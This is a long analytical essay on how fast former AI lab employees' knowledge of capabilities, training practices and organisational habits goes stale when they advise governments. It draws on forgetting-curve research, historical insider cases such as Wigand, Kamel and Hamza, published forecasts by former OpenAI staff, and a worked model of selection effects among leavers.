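Shlegeris's argument about competition doesn't settle this, because a company may hold back a model it thinks is too dangerous to release even when competition makes delay expensive. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, for example, while rivals were releasing models of their own. A precise answer would require knowing when staff began using each model and when outsiders could first examine it, and the labs hold the earlier date.

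When AI labs keep their research secret for longer, people who left recently keep their advantage for longer because their knowledge takes longer to spread, but people who left years ago have less public information to help them catch up. A government that relies on people who left several years ago therefore has more reason to worry about secrecy than one that keeps hiring recent leavers.

Regulation, demands from employees and the aftermath of a visible accident can push companies toward disclosure. California's SB 53 already requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models they use internally. Kokotajlo has proposed near-complete openness, a much more radical change that Shlegeris thinks would need political will that doesn't currently exist. With quarterly reports, an official in Sacramento would never be much more than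 three months behind on the subjects they cover, and a former employee who had left a year earlier would have little to add on those subjects.

### How fast the field moved in 2026

The assumed half-life of three months for capabilities can't be checked directly, but several published measurements give a sense of whether it is reasonable.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, and UK AISI had reached a similar figure for a stricter measure, which counts tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At that rate, time horizons would grow eightfold in a year. Someone who left a lab when its best model could handle two-hour tasks would still be describing that model 18 months later, when the lab's best model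 would handle tasks of about 45 hours, more than a working week.

The half-life in the model describes how quickly separate facts stop being true, so it differs from a doubling time, which shows how fast one number changes. Some facts about capabilities stay true through several doublings. For example, it may be true for years that the model gets worse when a task needs it to keep track of many files. But the claim that the model can't find a particular kind of security flaw without help can become false with a single release. Officials usually want to know about the second kind of limit, so a short half-life seems reasonable for the facts that matter to them.

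A former employee who knows that time horizons double every four months can also multiply the old figure by 23 and get close to the right answer, which is better than relying on the old figure alone. Anyone else can do the same because the trend is public, which is another example of diffusion.

Knowledge of which company is ahead goes out of date even sooner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the capability lead changed hands about every seven weeks, which would mean about 11 changes over 18 months. A former employee's answer to "which company has the best model?" is therefore likely to be wrong within two months unless they follow the news, which the official could also do.

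Seven weeks is also shorter than Shlegeris's 2.5 months, or about eleven weeks. A lab employee may know what their own company will release next, but a rival may well have taken the lead by the time it comes out. Insiders therefore have the least advantage in knowing what the world's best model can do, since much of the time that model belongs to another company.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, so roughly four months after a frontier capability appears, an official can download a model that has it and test it without anyone's permission. But the estimate measures performance and is much weaker evidence about methods, because developers who train on a stronger model's outputs can match its results without knowing how the other lab achieved them. A former lab employee's knowledge of what models can do might therefore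 stay ahead of public knowledge for only about four months, while their knowledge of how the lab built them might stay ahead for much longer.

### What a leaver can learn from public reports

Former employees can keep their knowledge of capabilities nearly current by reading outside tests and every system card their old lab publishes, and by using the models themselves. They probably learn more from a system card than officials do, because they have seen how staff choose the tests and what they tend to leave out.

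Former employees can bring their knowledge of a lab's capabilities up to date by studying its latest system card, but this gives them no advantage over other readers because the card is public. Their skill in interpreting it remains valuable. For example, they may notice that the lab has reported a model's average score on a dangerous task but not its best attempt.

Public reports are much less useful for keeping up with training practices, about which system cards give little detail. If Shlegeris, a full-time safety researcher with friends in the labs, can't find out how the labs do character training or train reasoning models, a former employee working in a ministry is unlikely to find out by reading public reports.

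Open-weight models fill part of the gap, although their developers withhold some details, such as the mixture of data they use. Shlegeris doesn't think the mixture matters much for safety. But a model from one company is weak evidence of how another company trains its own, and it doesn't show how staff responded when the training went wrong.

One commenter on the essay wondered why labs guard their alignment methods, since these seem less commercially sensitive than methods that raise capabilities, the moral case for publishing them is stronger, and safety researchers tend to have more outside contacts. The commenter thought that anyone pushing for openness should start with alignment methods. If labs agreed to publish them, the knowledge that makes former employees most useful to regulators would spread faster, and governments would need those employees less.

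Former employees' knowledge of training practices currently ages worst, because these practices change fairly fast and public sources do little to correct an old account of them. Knowledge of capabilities goes out of date faster, but former employees can renew it from public sources. Organisational habits are hard to follow from outside, but they change slowly. A regulator who asks someone who left a lab long ago how it now trains its models for safety is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than if they asked about capabilities or organisational habits, and less likely to notice the mistake.

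### Whether leavers forget

The discussion so far has assumed that former employees forget nothing. But people also lose facts and skills they stop using, even when the facts are still true and private. Researchers have studied this loss for decades, mostly in factories and psychology laboratories, but none of the studies below included AI researchers.

Economists began with firms. A factory usually needs less labour for each unit as it gains experience, and the usual way to measure experience was to count everything the factory had ever made. On that measure, a ship built five years ago teaches as much as one built last month. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested this with data from several organisations that built ships during the Second World War. They let experience shrink by a fixed proportion every month before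 adding the new month's output:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

Here $E$ is the stock of experience, $q$ is output and $\delta$ is the fraction of experience that survives each month. If $\delta$ is 1, nothing is lost. They found that knowledge gained through production depreciated quickly, and that the old measure significantly overstated how long it lasted. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, quotes César Hidalgo's summary, which gives a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a shipyard that stopped building would keep 3% to 14% of its experience after a year.

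Later work has not supported a figure that high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate from original records in the US National Archives. The records were detailed enough to account for changes in what the yards were building, which matters because a yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours, and this looks like forgetting. Thompson found much less forgetting than earlier studies reported and concluded that the rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo's summary gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month, which would mean a half-life of roughly 11 to 23 months. That is hard to reconcile with Thompson's own conclusion, which deserves more weight.

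The aircraft industry provides a more carefully measured case. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's record of the labour hours that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. Up to the 112th plane, the hours fell as a learning curve predicts, to about a sixth of what the first plane needed. Then they rose, although Lockheed had far more total experience by that point. Demand for airliners was erratic, and yearly output ranged from 4 planes to 42.

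Benkard ruled out a strike in late 1977 as the cause of the second peak in hours per plane, because production was already very low at the time and the peak came about three years later. The firm also did not seem to be keeping idle workers on the payroll, since hours per plane peaked when output was high. Allowing experience to depreciate added only one parameter to his model and cut its unexplained error from 12.9 to 2.9. His best estimate was that 96% of experience survived each month, which leaves 61% after a year and implies a half-life of about 17 months.

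Lockheed avoided changing its production process once a run was under way, because its managers believed the disruption would outweigh the gains. The 61% therefore reflects forgetting, with hardly any obsolescence. Frontier AI labs change their methods often, so former employees' knowledge becomes obsolete as well as being forgotten.

Benkard also estimated how much experience with one version of the plane helped in building another. Late in the production run, Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, built in the same plants by the same workforce. Only about 70% of the production tasks carried over. Knowledge of how a lab trained one generation of AI models may also transfer incompletely to the next. The comparison is loose, since a training method is easier to reuse than a worker's practised movements.

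These percentages overstate how fast an individual's knowledge fades, because firms lose knowledge partly by losing people. When a researcher leaves a lab, a study of the firm would count her departure as forgetting, but she keeps what she knows and a government that hires her gains it. Benkard says that his data can't separate individual forgetting from the effects of turnover, that perhaps no individual was forgetting anything, and that one worker's skills would be unlikely to fade as fast as the firm's experience did. Lockheed's agreement with its union added to the firm's losses, because staff could move to better jobs by seniority and a single vacancy could shift as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

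*On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separates the skill that individuals lose through lack of practice from the skill that organisations lose when people leave. It uses records of emergency calls handled by ambulance companies in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, in which performance on each call can be traced to particular paramedics. Both effects were sizeable, but the effect of turnover was twice as large. On this evidence, about a third of what an organisation forgets is skill that individuals have lost.

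If the same third applied to Lockheed, an individual would lose about 1.3% of their knowledge a month instead of 4%, and would keep roughly 85% after a year. This estimate is rough because it combines results from an aircraft factory and an ambulance service, but it suggests that a government shouldn't use the steep rates from the shipyard studies to judge how fast its advisers forget.

Psychologists have measured individual forgetting more directly, and their results look worse. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. Researchers typically trained people on a task, tested them immediately, and tested them again after a period without practice. Scores barely differed when the second test came right after training, but after more than a year without practice they had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations.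 If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then perform worse than about nine in ten newly trained people.

That last figure is weakly supported. The detailed results give a value nearer 1.3 for gaps of more than a year, based on three results covering 275 people. Losses also don't rise steadily with time, since the average was smaller after one to three months than after one to two weeks. The experiments used different tasks, which probably explains more of the variation than the length of the gap.

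Some of the comparisons within the review are more informative for judging leavers:

- Mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, suffered more than physical ones, with losses of 1.15 against 0.75 standard deviations.
- Accuracy suffered about three times as much as speed, so people out of practice may answer quickly and wrongly.
- People forgot slightly less when the test asked them to recognise something than when they had to recall it unaided.
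- The loss was about 2.1 when the second test took place in different conditions from the training and 0.9 when conditions were the same, though only four results involved different conditions.

The first two findings are a reason for caution about relying on a leaver's unaided judgment. The finding on recognition suggests an easy remedy. An official could show a leaver a lab's incident report or system card and ask what looks odd, instead of asking the leaver to describe from memory how the lab works. The finding on conditions may mean that leavers will do better with working models and test results to hand than in a committee room, although four findings are weak grounds for changing where they work.

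The experiments probably overstate how much a former lab employee would forget. In the review, 88% of the results came from laboratory studies, where people typically learned an unfamiliar task and had no further use for it. Earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues cite found that the best protection against forgetting is practice well beyond first getting something right, and researchers who have spent years running training experiments have had plenty of that practice. The review also excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the skill, as a former employee who advises on AI does every working day.

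*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a larger review covering 457 reports, gives half-lives that are easier to compare with the others. Unlike earlier reviews, it treated the time without practice as a continuous quantity. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained from training after about 6.5 months when researchers scored accuracy, and after about 13 months when they scored speed. These skills have a physical component, such as operating equipment. Judging whether a model has really improved is a different kind of skill, so the figures show only that unused skills can fade within a year. The review also found signs that occasional practice changes the rate of loss.

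The model can include forgetting as a third term. At a rough estimate of 85% retention a year, a leaver would still remember about 79% of everything after 18 months. The share of training recipes that is both still true and remembered would then fall from 13% to about 10%, and the share of organisational habits from 59% to about 47%. The share for capabilities would barely change because it was already close to zero. Where facts change quickly, knowledge is lost mainly because it goes out of date, not because people forget it.

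Research skill lasts longer than knowledge of a lab's recent work. Knowing how to design a test that a model can't easily fool, or how to tell a real improvement from a lucky run, stays useful through many generations of models. People are probably more likely to lose this skill through lack of practice than to find it out of date. A former lab employee who tests new models every week at UK AISI keeps using it, but one who has spent three years writing briefings for ministers may have lost much of it, perhaps without noticing.

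## How earlier insiders' accounts held up

Half-lives and forgetting curves give only a rough idea of how far an official should trust a former insider. Comparing what insiders told a government with what came out later is a more direct test. Former AI lab staff are hard to test this way, because most of their advice has been private or too recent to check. Other fields have older cases with clearer outcomes, including a tobacco executive who helped the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two Iraqi defectors who described Saddam Hussein's weapons. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the forecasts that two former OpenAI employees published soon after they left.

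| Insider | Left | Gave the account | Main claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Wigand | 1993 | 1994 | His company manipulated nicotine | Company and customs records | Held up |
| Hussein Kamel | 8 August 1995 | 22 August 1995 | Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons but kept the designs | Search of Iraq after the 2003 invasion | Largely held up |
| Khidir Hamza | 1994 or 1995 | 31 July 2002 | Iraq could have three nuclear weapons by 2005 | The same search | Wrong |
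| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 | June 2024 | Human-level AI was plausible by 2027 | Public results | Mixed so far, main claim not yet due |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | April 2025 | AI would automate AI research during 2027 | His and his co-authors' own grading | Too fast so far |

Five people are a tiny, non-random sample. The three older cases are well known partly because investigators eventually found out who was right.

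### Wigand and the tobacco records

Wigand was vice-president for research and development at Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, and Carnegie Council's *Jeffrey S. Wigand* dates his time there from 1989 to 1993. After the company dismissed him, he reluctantly signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. PBS reports that an FDA agent called to ask for his help, and that he decided to talk after watching tobacco executives, including his former boss, tell Congress that nicotine was not addictive.

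David Kessler, who ran the FDA at the time, explained in court years later that the agency had to show that the companies meant the nicotine in cigarettes to affect the body (Kessler, *Written Direct Testimony*, 2004). Laboratory tests could measure the nicotine but could not show why it was there. Someone who had run the company's research could explain why and tell investigators what to look for.

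In 1994 Wigand told the FDA about "impact boosting", the use of additives to strengthen the effect of nicotine, and about a project to grow genetically engineered tobacco known as Y-1. That June, Kessler told a congressional subcommittee that customs records showed Brown & Williamson importing Y-1 leaf from Brazil. By the end of the summer Wigand had helped the FDA obtain thousands of pages of material. He later repeated both charges under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit over the cost of treating smokers, and PBS reported that investigators were looking into what the company had told the FDA about both subjects.

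Officials had some reason to be wary of Jeffrey Wigand. He had lost his job at Brown & Williamson, and one campaigner he approached in 1993 suspected at first that he was an industry spy. But the FDA could check his claims against the company's records, so it didn't have to decide whether he was trustworthy. His knowledge was about a year old by then, which hardly mattered because the agency wanted to know what the company had already done. He remained useful after the FDA had the documents. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* credits him with helping to make sense of them and explaining how the company manipulated nicotine.

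A former AI lab employee could help a regulator in the same way, by saying which month the lab ran a particular test and which team wrote it up, provided the regulator can demand the write-up.

### Kamel and what Iraq had destroyed

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. Two weeks later, Rolf Ekeus and two other inspectors questioned him in Amman. Ekeus headed the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was disarming Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

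UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the meeting, which lasted about three hours. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons, and that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and missiles. He said there had been no nuclear weapons to destroy. But he also said that Iraq had kept blueprints on microfiche, and that its Special Guards had hidden two Scud launchers as a first step towards resuming production.

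The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, largely confirmed Kamel's account. Its findings appear in the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons shortly after the Gulf War. It found no substantial chemical stockpiles, but it did find that Iraq had kept a set of its nuclear documents. Kamel had also warned in 1995 that Iraqi engineers were still working on missile designs, and by 2002 Iraq had deployed missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit.

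He was much less reliable on some other points:

- He gave three different dates for the destruction of the biological weapons: after the inspectors arrived, before they arrived, and in the month they came.
- He denied that Iraq had launched a crash programme in 1990 to build a bomb from reactor fuel. The Iraqi government had already admitted to it, and the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reported that it could have shortened Iraq's path to a weapon.
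- He dismissed as a joke the idea that he had been responsible for concealing the past programmes. The Iraq Survey Group found that he had ordered staff to gather up the incriminating nuclear documents and equipment, which were then hidden.

Kamel was therefore right about the weapons but misleading about his own part in hiding them. He had a reason to mislead, as he planned to campaign against the regime from exile and wanted to appear blameless. A former lab employee who has sat on a safety committee may likewise describe the lab's tests accurately but overstate their own objections.

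The way inspectors asked questions also weakened some of Kamel's answers. Ekeus suggested that there had been 25 missile warheads for biological agents, and Kamel agreed. Iraq later declared the same number, but Kamel's agreement added little because Ekeus had supplied the figure. An official questioning a former insider should ask for a figure before mentioning one.

His defection also produced documents. On 20 August, two days before the interview, UNSCOM's team was taken to a farm that supposedly belonged to Kamel's family. According to the IAEA, the farm held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of papers and other items covering all categories of weapons. Iraq then became more cooperative and gave much fuller accounts of its old programmes. The inspectors probably learned more from Iraq's reaction to his departure than from the three-hour interview.

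Kamel's central claim stayed out of public view until early 2003. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed* recounts a Newsweek report that the inspectors had kept it quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more, and quotes a CIA spokesman who called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Kamel could not be questioned again because members of his own clan had killed him after he returned to Iraq in February 1996.

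By then his account was more than seven years old, and inspectors had been absent from Iraq for about four of those years. An analyst would have been right to wonder whether Iraq had started again, but it hadn't, so the account was still accurate.

### Hamza and what Iraq was doing now

Khidir Hamza worked on the design of Iraq's nuclear weapon. He left the country in 1994 according to PBS's *Background*, or in 1995 according to Fox News' *Iraqi Defector Warns Congress of Saddam's Weapons*. He testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 31 July 2002, about seven or eight years after leaving. His direct knowledge of the programme was probably older still, because Kamel told UNSCOM that Hamza had moved to Baghdad University before he left Iraq.

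The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Hearings to Examine Threats, Responses, and Regional Considerations Surrounding Iraq* (2002) include his spoken and written testimony. He said that Iraq was in the final stages of putting together its uranium enrichment programme and had enough uranium to produce material for three bombs by 2005. He also said that weapons work had "continued unhindered" behind a cover of civilian contracts, and that the computer his team had used to design the bomb was now in a hospital on the edge of Baghdad.

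The Iraq Survey Group found that enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since. It also reported that Iraq's economic decline made it very hard to retain scientists and that many went abroad, whereas Hamza had argued that Saddam kept a tight grip on them because he valued them more than equipment. Hamza was partly right, since a number of former enrichment engineers did keep government jobs that could preserve their skills.

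He told the senators that the uranium figures came from German intelligence, and he cited a recent defector for the claim that every secret unit had a backup site. So he was passing on other people's reports about what Iraq was doing in 2002, the question that mattered most to the committee. He also said that high-level defections had stopped after Kamel's and that very little information was leaving the country, which was a good reason to doubt any account of the programme, including his own.

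The press overstated Hamza's authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Warns of Iraq's Nuclear Gains* (2002) introduced him as the programme's former director, while the Senate's witness list described him as a "former Iraqi nuclear physicist". In 1995 Kamel had called him useless and "a professional liar". Kamel was a fellow exile whose account of himself was unreliable, so his opinion is poor evidence about Hamza's honesty. But he had been in charge of the weapons industries, so his remarks were at least a reason to check how senior Hamza had been.

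Hamza was more accurate about events from his own time. His written testimony described the 1990 crash programme, which Kamel had denied. He also mentioned that Iraq had since declared the programme, so he may have been repeating public information.

A senator who accepted Hamza's testimony would also have had trouble naming any discovery that could show he was wrong. He warned that if inspectors returned and found nothing, Russia and France would declare that the United States had no case, and he called this a danger to weigh before letting inspectors back in. He thought that nothing short of regime change was likely to work.

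### How intelligence agencies handled their sources

According to the Arms Control Association, the Silberman-Robb commission told President Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. Former insiders were only part of the reason. On nuclear weapons, the commission mainly blamed the agencies' analysis of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were centrifuge parts but Iraq almost certainly wanted for rockets.

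Human sources did far more damage to the intelligence on biological weapons. The agencies relied most on "Curveball", an Iraqi engineer whose nearly 100 reports of mobile germ laboratories proved to be fabricated. The Pentagon service that distributed those reports never tried to vet him.

The handling of a second source shows a failure that is easier to repeat. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, introduced him to the Defense Intelligence Agency, and he gave one report on mobile laboratories. In May 2002 the agency's collectors issued a notice that he was a fabricator but failed to recall the report. It was back in use by July and was used in the main intelligence estimate in October. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, drew on it in his February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council without knowing about the notice. Another asylum seeker took back his story later that year,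 and the agency never recalled or corrected his report either.

The commission said that analysts can judge whether a source's story is consistent and technically plausible, but the people who collect it also have to confirm that he had the access he claims, test his reliability and motives, and make sure that nobody hostile controls him. It also noted that daily reports on one topic seem to confirm each other even when they all come from the same person. An official would face the same problem with three former employees of one lab who had all heard the same rumour.

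The agencies' most outdated information was arguably their own knowledge from 1991, which was true but misled them about 2002. After the Gulf War they had learned, partly from defectors, that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than anyone had thought, and a decade later they were determined not to be fooled again. In 1998 some sources reported that low-level nuclear research was continuing, while others reported that it had all stopped. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq was still hiding weapons, but found that analysts had come to presume it and treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment.

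Governments could make a similar mistake about AI labs. If a former employee revealed that a lab once hid a bad test result, a regulator would be right to look harder at that lab's next report. But if the regulator then treated every good result as evidence of a cover-up, no later evidence could correct that impression, even after the lab had replaced the people responsible.

### Forecasts by former OpenAI staff

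Forecasts are a harder test than reports because the forecaster has to be right about something that hasn't happened yet. They also come with dates, which makes it easier to check how they held up.

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so it shows how well he forecast without inside access. On the whole, its year-by-year account of 2022 to 2026 was an unusually good forecast. More than a year before ChatGPT, he expected training runs costing more than $100 million, models that improve by writing out their reasoning, and American export controls on AI chips. He was wrong to put expert-level play at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, since Meta's Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet much more sharply than they have.

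Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a year after he left OpenAI, with four co-authors, none of whom came from a frontier lab. The month-by-month scenario describes a fictional company that builds AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, uses it to speed up its own research, and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues later graded their own scenario. On quantitative measures, they put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in a later update at about 75%. The scenario places the superhuman programmer 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that milestone would take about 35 months and arrive in spring 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months and arrive in autumn 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but progress in the scenario accelerates once AI does much of the research, so a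 small early delay could grow or shrink.

For example, the scenario has AI agents scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, but the best published scores that August were about 75%.

Forecasters who grade themselves choose which measures count and how to average them, so an outsider might have arrived at a different percentage. Still, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a result unfavourable to them, which is some evidence of good faith. The scenario described one path they considered plausible, and some of them expected the milestones to arrive later than its dates. That makes a miss on timing less serious, although most readers probably took the title literally.

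Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. He published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on where AI was heading, two months later. Three of its dated predictions can already be compared with events:

- He put the largest training clusters of 2024 at about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI switched on a cluster of that size in September. This was correct, but the press had already reported that companies were building clusters on that scale, so it was hardly a forecast.
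- He calculated that if OpenAI's revenue kept doubling every six months, it would reach a rate of $10 billion a year by late 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI told CNBC in June 2025 that it had got there, a few months late.
- He expected AI systems to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few graduates could match. On long, untidy office work the answer is less clear, and he didn't define "outpace" precisely enough to settle it.

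Leopold Aschenbrenner's best-known claim, that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027, can't be judged yet. His record so far is fairly good, but he wrote that he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. That record therefore shows how well he extended public trend lines and is weak evidence of the value of what he had seen at OpenAI.

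### Current staff and outside experts

Former employees' errors mean little unless others did better. Current staff have also been surprised, for example by ChatGPT's success and the quality of DeepSeek V3. Buck Shlegeris says ChatGPT surprised even people like him, who had already talked to similar chatbots. So using the technology early did not help people foresee the public's response.

Outside experts have sometimes underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the error in *AI 2027*. They forecast that AI would score 14% on one coding benchmark, and the best score was 33%. An official who had planned around *AI 2027* would instead have prepared too early. Having safeguards ready too early is usually less harmful than having them ready too late, but officials may stop listening to people whose predicted dates keep passing.

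These comparisons are loose. The experts answered one question about one benchmark, while *AI 2027* covers dozens of quantities. Nobody has asked former employees, current staff and outsiders the same questions at the same time. A fair test would do that and have someone other than the respondents grade the answers.

Inside knowledge probably helps with certain forecasts, particularly by ruling out possibilities. Shlegeris mentions a scenario by Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, that depends partly on large gains from scaling up reinforcement learning. OpenAI's staff probably had early reason to doubt such gains, so a former employee could have warned a government not to plan around that scenario.

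### Whether judgment outlasts facts

If judgment in general lasts as well as research skill probably does, an adviser who left a lab several years ago could still be worth consulting on what to believe and what to expect, even without current facts.

Kokotajlo's record gives this some support. He forecast well in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so his judgment can't have come from working there, and there's no obvious reason why he would have lost it by leaving. But his second forecast, *AI 2027*, has so far fitted events less closely than his first seemed to, despite two years of inside access in between. That doesn't mean working at OpenAI made him worse, because the 2021 essay is mostly qualitative and easy to read charitably, while *AI 2027* is full of numbers and dates. Still, the two forecasts provide no evidence that inside access made him better.

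Wigand's judgment lasted, since after he lost access to new documents he could still interpret those from the company and period he knew. Hamza, however, applied his understanding of how Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme in the 1980s to a country he had left years earlier. By then the same signs, such as scientists moving to civilian firms and the absence of any large nuclear site, meant that the programme was over. His judgment had gone out of date along with his facts, which was harder to notice because a judgment isn't tied to a date the way a fact is.

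The nearest AI equivalent might be a researcher who learned at a lab in 2023 that a sudden jump in test scores usually meant the test questions had leaked into the training data. That suspicion was sensible then, but an adviser who still applied it as a rule in 2026 could dismiss a real jump in a dangerous capability. A regulator can guard against this by asking advisers for predictions that events can prove wrong, such as "This lab will miss its own deadline for publishing the safety report." After a few such predictions, the regulator will know more about an adviser than it could learn from a job title.

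## Whether those who leave are typical of those who stay

Former employees tell governments what their old colleagues believe. A regulator can't check those claims by waiting, as it can to see whether an adviser's predictions come true. One former employee may say that most researchers at a lab are frightened of what they are building, while another says that hardly anyone thinks about it. Either could be honest and still wrong because of a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people an official hears from are not a random sample of the group they came from. People who leave a company and then talk about it may differ from those still working there.

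### Four filters between a lab and a government

Before a former employee's view reaches a minister, the person has to leave the lab, speak publicly, get an invitation from officials, and take up the role, which requires that they accept and that nobody in government blocks them. A strong opinion can change their chances of getting through each stage.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom are deeply worried about the technology. Over a year, 20% of the worried staff and 10% of the rest leave. A quarter of the worried leavers speak out, compared with 1% of the other leavers. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the effects of leaving and speaking out combine.

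| Stage | Deeply worried | Everyone else | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the staff | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Leave | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Speak publicly | 5 | 0.9 | 85% |

The 0.9 is an average. In some years one contented leaver would speak up, and in others none would.

About 85% of the leavers who speak publicly are worried, compared with 10% of staff. An official who interviewed all 110 leavers would find that 18% were deeply worried, which isn't far from the figure for staff. Nearly all the distortion arises because the leavers who speak publicly differ from the rest, so a government could remove most of it by seeking out people who left quietly.

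The calculation is easier to adapt in odds, meaning the number of worried people for every person who isn't worried:

$$\text{odds among speakers} = \frac{100}{900} \times \frac{0.20}{0.10} \times \frac{0.25}{0.01} \approx 5.6$$

The first fraction is the odds that a staff member is worried. The other two are how many times more likely worried people are than others to leave and, after leaving, to speak. Their product is 50.

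Officials have to estimate how many of a lab's staff are worried from the views of the people who speak publicly. If 85% of those people are worried, and worried staff are 50 times as likely to speak publicly as other staff, then about 10% of the staff are worried. If worried staff are only 5 times as likely to speak, the figure is about 53%, and if they are equally likely, it is 85%. Officials who hear mostly alarm from former employees therefore can't tell how common worry is inside the lab unless they have some idea how much more likely worried staff are to speak.

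Invitations can raise or lower the share of advisers who are worried about AI. A legislature holding a hearing on AI risk will look for people with warnings to give, while a ministry that wants investment may prefer people without any. If officials were one-fifth as likely to invite a worried speaker as a contented one, the worried share among invited advisers would fall to about 53%, still more than five times the share among staff. The last filter may have little to do with a person's opinions. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, reportedly because of where he had worked.

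### Claims about opinion and claims about events

Selection most weakens claims about how common a view is. "Most of my colleagues think the tests are inadequate" is only as reliable as the speaker's sample of colleagues, which an official can't see. But the truth of "The lab released the model in March before the biology tests had finished" doesn't depend on whether the witness is typical. Jeffrey Wigand, who informed the FDA about the tobacco industry, was a highly untypical tobacco executive, but customs records confirmed what he said about the imported leaf.

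An official should therefore split what a leaver says into these two kinds before deciding how much to trust it. But selection also has some effect on accounts of events. Someone who resigned in anger will remember the test the lab skipped and may not mention the forty it completed. The skipped test is real, but the official doesn't know whether the lab skips one test in forty or one in two.

Those who leave can also differ from those who stay in how they interpret what they saw. Suppose fifty people watch a manager overrule a tester in a meeting, and most think the manager had a decent reason. The two who think it was a cover-up are the most likely to leave and describe it. Their account of the meeting may be accurate in every detail, even though their view of the manager's motive is the most extreme of the fifty. It helps to ask such a witness who was present and what anyone wrote down,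 and then to ask someone else who was there how they interpreted it.

### How many leave, and where they go

Published figures give a rough check on the assumed departure rates. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment data, counted how many of the people the labs hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% were still at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If the yearly rate was constant, Anthropic lost about 11% of its remaining hires each year, DeepMind 12%, OpenAI 18% and Meta 20%.

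In the worked example 11% of staff leave in a year, the same rate as at Anthropic. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. The labs seem to lose people somewhat faster, although recent hires probably leave any employer more readily than long-serving staff. The retention figures describe people who joined before early 2023, when the labs were much smaller, and SignalFire's newer report doesn't update them.

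Most departures have little to do with protest. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined a direct competitor. Others founded companies, including David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and left after nearly 13 years.

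Nobody has counted how many people leave mainly for money, but staff often mention it. Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons that included cash-heavy offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the race. Some researchers also disliked DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to products and its tighter rules on publishing. When several founding members of the start-up Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI, a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, that the exits "have more to do with money than otherwise". Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* also lists access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds as reasons for leaving.

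Someone who moves from DeepMind to Meta has left a lab but is of little use to a government, since the new employer has its own secrets and lawyers. Hiring by competitors therefore also affects who is available to advise. If 60% of the ordinary leavers in the worked example joined rivals, as at DeepMind, but only 30% of the worried ones did, 36 ordinary leavers and 14 worried ones would be free to advise. Worried leavers would then make up 28% of the available pool before anyone had spoken publicly.

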